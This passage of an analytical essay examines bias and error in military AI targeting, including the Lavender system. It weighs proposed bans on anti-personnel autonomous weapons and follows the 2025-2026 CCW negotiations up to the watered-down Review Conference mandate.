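Chandler describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks, armed with spears, to attack red balloons and spare the other colours. Some cadets' tanks burst "civilian" balloons indiscriminately. Even the careful cadets had an easy task, because the organisers had already marked the enemy by colour.

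### Lavender

The most detailed account of a proxy in use is Yuval Abraham's investigation of Israel's Lavender system, which +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army knew from checking a sample that about 10 per cent of those marked had been marked in error. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it wrongly, even by the army's own definition of a militant.

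The 20-second check was meant to confirm that a target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings and any woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check could catch some of the software's errors, but it could not detect when a civilian man had been wrongly listed.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is therefore partly about what officers did with the software's output, which outsiders cannot easily check.

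Acheson goes further than the reporting when they describe the case as the "categorisation of all men" as terrorists or militants. Even 37,000 people are a small fraction of the men in Gaza, so being male was not enough to put somebody on the list. A man already on the list passed the last check just by being male, and the sources complain that the person approving the attack checked almost nothing else.

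### Better data, testing and audits

Engineers have proposed remedies for much of this bias. Mohan and Cho's factsheet for UNIDIR recommends representative data, audits of military AI and a gender review as part of each country's legal review of new weapons. Chandler describes two documents that would help. A "datasheet" records what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it, and a "model card" reports how well a program performs on different groups. The model card for one smile detector showed that it often classed older men as smiling when they were not, and its developers suggested further training on pictures of older men. SIPRI adds that armies should tell operators what the training data contained and hire people who know the local culture.

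SIPRI nevertheless concludes that nobody can remove bias entirely. For example, participants in its February 2025 workshop discussed a hypothetical weapon that would hold its fire when it detected arms raised above the head, and several objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. Surrenders are also rare, so engineers have few examples to learn from. Private companies build many of the underlying models without knowing where an army will use them, and some will not disclose their training data.

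Bruun and Bo acknowledge that this remedy can mean more surveillance, because data that represent a local population have to come from that population. Acheson regards surveillance as a tool of patriarchy, and from that perspective collecting more data is hardly a remedy.

### An invented example: two groups of 5,000

Suppose these measures succeed. A program scans two groups of 5,000 people, each with 50 fighters, and flags 90 per cent of the fighters in both. At first it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians in group A and 5 per cent of those in group B. Engineers then reduce group B's error rate to 1 per cent.

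| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Civilians flagged | about 50 | about 248 | about 50 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 52% | 85% | 52% |

The engineers have ended the disparity and taken almost 200 civilians off the list, but about half of the people flagged in each group are still civilians. There are 99 civilians for every fighter, so wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of them puts more civilians than fighters on the list. To get civilians down to a tenth of those flagged, the program would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 1,000.

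Equal treatment and safety are different goals. The engineers could also have closed the gap by letting group A's rate rise to 5 per cent, and an auditor who checked only the gap would have approved the change.

Where a system is used matters as much as how it is programmed. If 1,000 of the 5,000 people were fighters, the same 1 per cent error rate would mean that 40 of the 940 people flagged, or about 4 per cent, were civilians. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores, which would rule out attacks on people. This is close to Acheson's position on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, though the experts did not share Acheson's opposition to military AI in general. SIPRI invited only 15 experts to its workshop and held five other interviews. For decision-support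 systems, SIPRI recommends repeated human checks.

### Weapons programmed to hunt a group

Acheson replies to the engineers that accuracy does not protect a group from someone who wants to kill its members. Whoever writes a target profile can choose conditions that pick out an ethnic or religious minority. As evidence that people would do this, Acheson cites surveillance and policing. Authorities have marked trans people for surveillance because of their clothes, and predictive policing software relies on race, neighbourhood and income. Acheson gives no example of a weapon programmed this way.

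Acheson also claims that the largest AI producers reject any attempt to reduce bias. Most of their evidence concerns the US government, including a NIST instruction that dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partner scientists. NIST has nevertheless continued to publish its demographic figures.

The reply holds up without that claim. A program that failed to recognise a third of a minority would be a poor tool for persecuting it, so a government that wanted to persecute the minority would try to fix the fault. SIPRI's advice on better data would help that government, since it recommends datasets that include local religious minorities, family structures and dialects. Auditors would find nothing wrong with the result, because the software would be doing what its owner wanted.

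The law already prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. A separate rule forbids discrimination by race, religion or sex in the treatment of prisoners and others in an army's power, but according to SIPRI, it is unclear whether that rule covers the choice of targets.

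## A ban on weapons that target people, or rules for using them?

No government at the Geneva talks defends attacks on civilians, but governments disagree about whether weapons that choose their own targets need specific laws. The United States, Russia and several other states resist new binding rules, whether bans or regulations. Most campaigners want a treaty that would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons and regulate others. Acheson supports that call but also wants armed forces to stop using AI altogether.

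### The treaty campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots, Article 36, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) propose much the same treaty. It would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, however accurate they are, and weapons that operate without meaningful human control, for example because their users cannot predict what will set them off. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. The ICRC has recommended this approach since May 2021. It suggests allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, keeping the weapons away from civilians, limiting how long and over how large an area they operate, and requiring a supervisor who can switch them off.

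Article 36 itself has said that a ban on targeting people would not be enough. A weapon that targets lorries rather than people could still kill many drivers in a busy town. Limits on time, place and type of target are meant to prevent that, and they would protect anyone living in the town more than the ban would.

The ban's advantage is that it is fairly simple to apply, because engineers know whether they are writing a profile of a human body. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether an officer had meaningful control over one attack among hundreds.

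### Acheson's further demand

In the April 2025 submission, Acheson calls governance of military AI "insufficient" and asks for a global prohibition. The cases they rely on help explain why, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would have stopped neither American signature strikes nor Israel's use of Lavender. Humans approved the targets in the American strikes and, at least formally, in Israel's use of Lavender.

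Armed forces now use such software on a large scale. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The campaign's proposed ban would not cover this kind of decision-support system as long as a person approves each attack, however quickly.

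Acheson's remedy is very broad. Armed forces also use AI to translate documents, schedule repairs and look for buried mines, and the arguments about dehumanisation and bias are weak for those uses. Somebody who accepts everything Acheson writes about targeting could still prefer a narrower rule, such as requiring a person to properly examine every target that software proposes. Acheson's demand makes more sense as part of WILPF's opposition to war in general, which most governments do not share.

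### The case against new law

Opponents of a treaty argue first that existing law is enough. The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid excessive civilian harm and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. On this view, it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot meet those requirements, so a ban would only add needless restrictions on weapons that can. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a report in *The Guardian*.

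This argument works well for the sentry gun in an open field, because an army could not lawfully switch it on knowing that it would shoot farmers. But the law is unsettled once the army has fenced the field. The ban would forbid the gun there too, so it would change the law most in that case.

National controls are also easy to change. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, but President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and by late September the Pentagon had not released the new version. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes a related dispute from early 2026, in which Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract reportedly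 bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit changes if the policy does.

The second argument is that autonomy can spare civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW, the United States gave examples such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that helps commanders see where civilians are, and automated guidance that makes strikes more accurate. These benefits are real, but few of them require a weapon that searches for people, so the anti-personnel ban would still allow most of them. They are a much stronger objection to Acheson's wider prohibition, which could deprive a commander of software that warns of civilians near a target.

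A government using the argument against the narrower ban would have to show that a weapon that finds and attacks people in the open makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Even Heller accepts that this may never be possible in dense cities. The argument is strongest for empty stretches of front line, where there are few civilians to protect.

Military advantage also matters. An Associated Press report in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. This motive does not refute their legal argument, but it helps explain why better drafting has not persuaded them.

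### Hard cases

The two proposed prohibitions cover different things. The table shows how each would apply to five cases, assuming that the campaign's ban covers only weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

| Weapon or software | Ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Ban on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that seeks the radar signature of a tank | Legal, within limits | Illegal if it uses AI |
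| Sentry gun that fires by itself at warm, upright, moving shapes | Illegal | Legal if its software is too simple to count as AI |
| The same gun, with a guard who decides on each shot | Legal | Legal if its software is too simple to count as AI |
| Drone that homes in on one person's mobile phone and explodes | Depends on the wording | Illegal if it uses AI |
| Software that lists suspects for an officer to approve | Legal | Illegal |

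A missile that identifies tanks by sensor data poses a problem for anyone who supports the ban on grounds of dignity. If a soldier is owed a human judgement before he is killed, so is a tank's crew. Campaigners can reply that the missile's target profile describes a vehicle rather than a person. That is true, but the missile still kills the crew without a human judgement.

The law gives a better reason for treating the cases differently. A tank in service is a military target whoever is inside it, so a sensor that recognises tanks has recognised something an army may normally attack. A sensor that recognises human bodies may have found a civilian. This justifies drawing the line between objects and people, but the argument rests on the risk of mistakes and would be somewhat weaker if machines became good at identifying who may lawfully be attacked.

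An army could make the sentry gun legal under the ban just by adding a button and a guard to press it, even if the guard pressed it every time a light came on. Campaigners therefore need their standard of meaningful human control as well as the ban, because without it almost anything could count as approval.

A drone that targets a phone formally attacks an object, even though it is built to hit the person carrying it, so a ban on weapons that target people might not cover it. A treaty could close this gap by treating anything a person wears or carries as part of the person. Drafters would then have to decide whether to include motorbikes, and any limit they chose would leave some people unprotected.

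### The landmine treaty

States have made distinctions like these before. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, although they kill drivers and passengers. Under the treaty, a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier sets it off by hand and illegal if it has a tripwire. The prohibition depends on what triggers the weapon, as a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would, and most states have found that workable.

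Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, though the treaty has no provision for doing so. Most of the world's states are still parties. But the countries that left have long borders to defend and a much larger neighbour, and a gun that guards a field without a soldier would appeal to them for the same reasons as a mine.

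A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than a ban on mines. A government that gives up mines has to destroy its stockpile, which others can watch, and would need time and money to build a new one. A target profile is a computer file, so an army could show inspectors a drone that attacks only vehicles and load a profile for people the following week. Inspectors would have to examine software that governments treat as secret, or rely on evidence from the battlefield.

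### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of an instrument by consensus, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed these elements in a rolling text. The text combined prohibitions with regulations, as campaigners wanted, but it contained no specific prohibition on weapons that target people.

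Under the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", including bias in datasets. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, explains that the chair chose this wording to replace "detect, correct or mitigate". The new wording is stronger in one respect, because the old one arguably let a state mitigate bias without trying to correct it. The chair also removed a reference to AI models so that states would consider other sources of bias too.

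But "as much as possible" leaves a lot to the discretion of the state concerned, and "unintended" excludes the deliberate programming that Acheson fears. Acheson describes an online meeting on 28 January 2026 where some participants wanted a firmer link between algorithmic bias and the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Some also asked for an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people. By then the chair was already urging delegations to stop proposing new ideas and look for compromises, because the group's mandate expired that year.

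Participants also objected to a paragraph that would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken the idea from the treaty on cluster munitions. Critics said that he had left out that treaty's requirement to report on the weapons kept, and that the paragraph would cover weapons the law of war already forbade.

### March to September 2026

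Support for negotiations grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The number passed 70 during the session of 2–6 March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, just over half of the 128. That might have been enough if the CCW decided by majority, but it decides by consensus.

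At the same session the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reports that many delegations thought this too weak. Some states had objected that human control does not appear in existing law. Pakistan answered that the test should be whether a safeguard meets the problems of this century, and the ICRC added that the text should contain specific new measures as well as restate old rules. This exchange is central to the disagreement because a text limited to existing law could never include the ban on targeting people.

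Speaking for Human Rights Watch on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty told delegates that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but accepted that this could be left for negotiations. In the statement, printed in the organisation's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she urged states to keep the references to bias and to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. She warned that anything less would undo their progress.

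They adopted a weaker document. According to the *Post*, as relayed by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it behind closed doors. They removed the requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, and a provision on ethical considerations. The final report also no longer refers to design and development, or to the explainability and traceability that would help investigators find out why a system selected a target. IANS does not list the bias clause among the deletions.

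The two delegations also deleted a provision that would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. It would have covered decision-support systems, which the anti-personnel ban would not. This may have been the most significant loss for Acheson, because the provision was a modest version of the protection Acheson wants and much weaker than a ban on military AI.

The remaining text still described human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law, and restricted weapons that cannot operate within it. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. Governments still interpreted the report differently. Turkey said, according to another UN transcript, that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and that the group's work should not become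 the basis for a binding instrument.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless described the weakened report as a sufficient basis for negotiations. This is in some tension with Docherty's warning six days earlier, but campaigners had little to gain by rejecting the only agreed text shortly before governments were to decide what to do with it.

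### The Review Conference of November 2026

That decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. On 22 October, 50 states, including Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico but not the United Kingdom, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year.

By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Some of them may still oppose a ban on weapons that target people, since a government can want binding rules and also want to keep its sentry guns.

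Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. He writes for Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty, so his account comes from one side. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the proposal's main terms in square brackets to mark them as disputed. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.

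At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a promise of a treaty, but a ban would at least have been on the agenda. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

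States agreed to draw up an instrument over the next two years by consensus, which means any one of them can block it. They did not settle whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that some would take a less positive view. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

The conference president, Julien Thoni, gave the most hopeful reading in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He said the work should establish which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate instead. Campaigners want to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons whether or not a particular use would be lawful today, so even on Thoni's reading they would first have to persuade Russia and the United States that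 the instrument should create new law.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after the CCW's consensus rule had held them back, though neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty. A group of willing states could do the same and include a ban on targeting people from the start.
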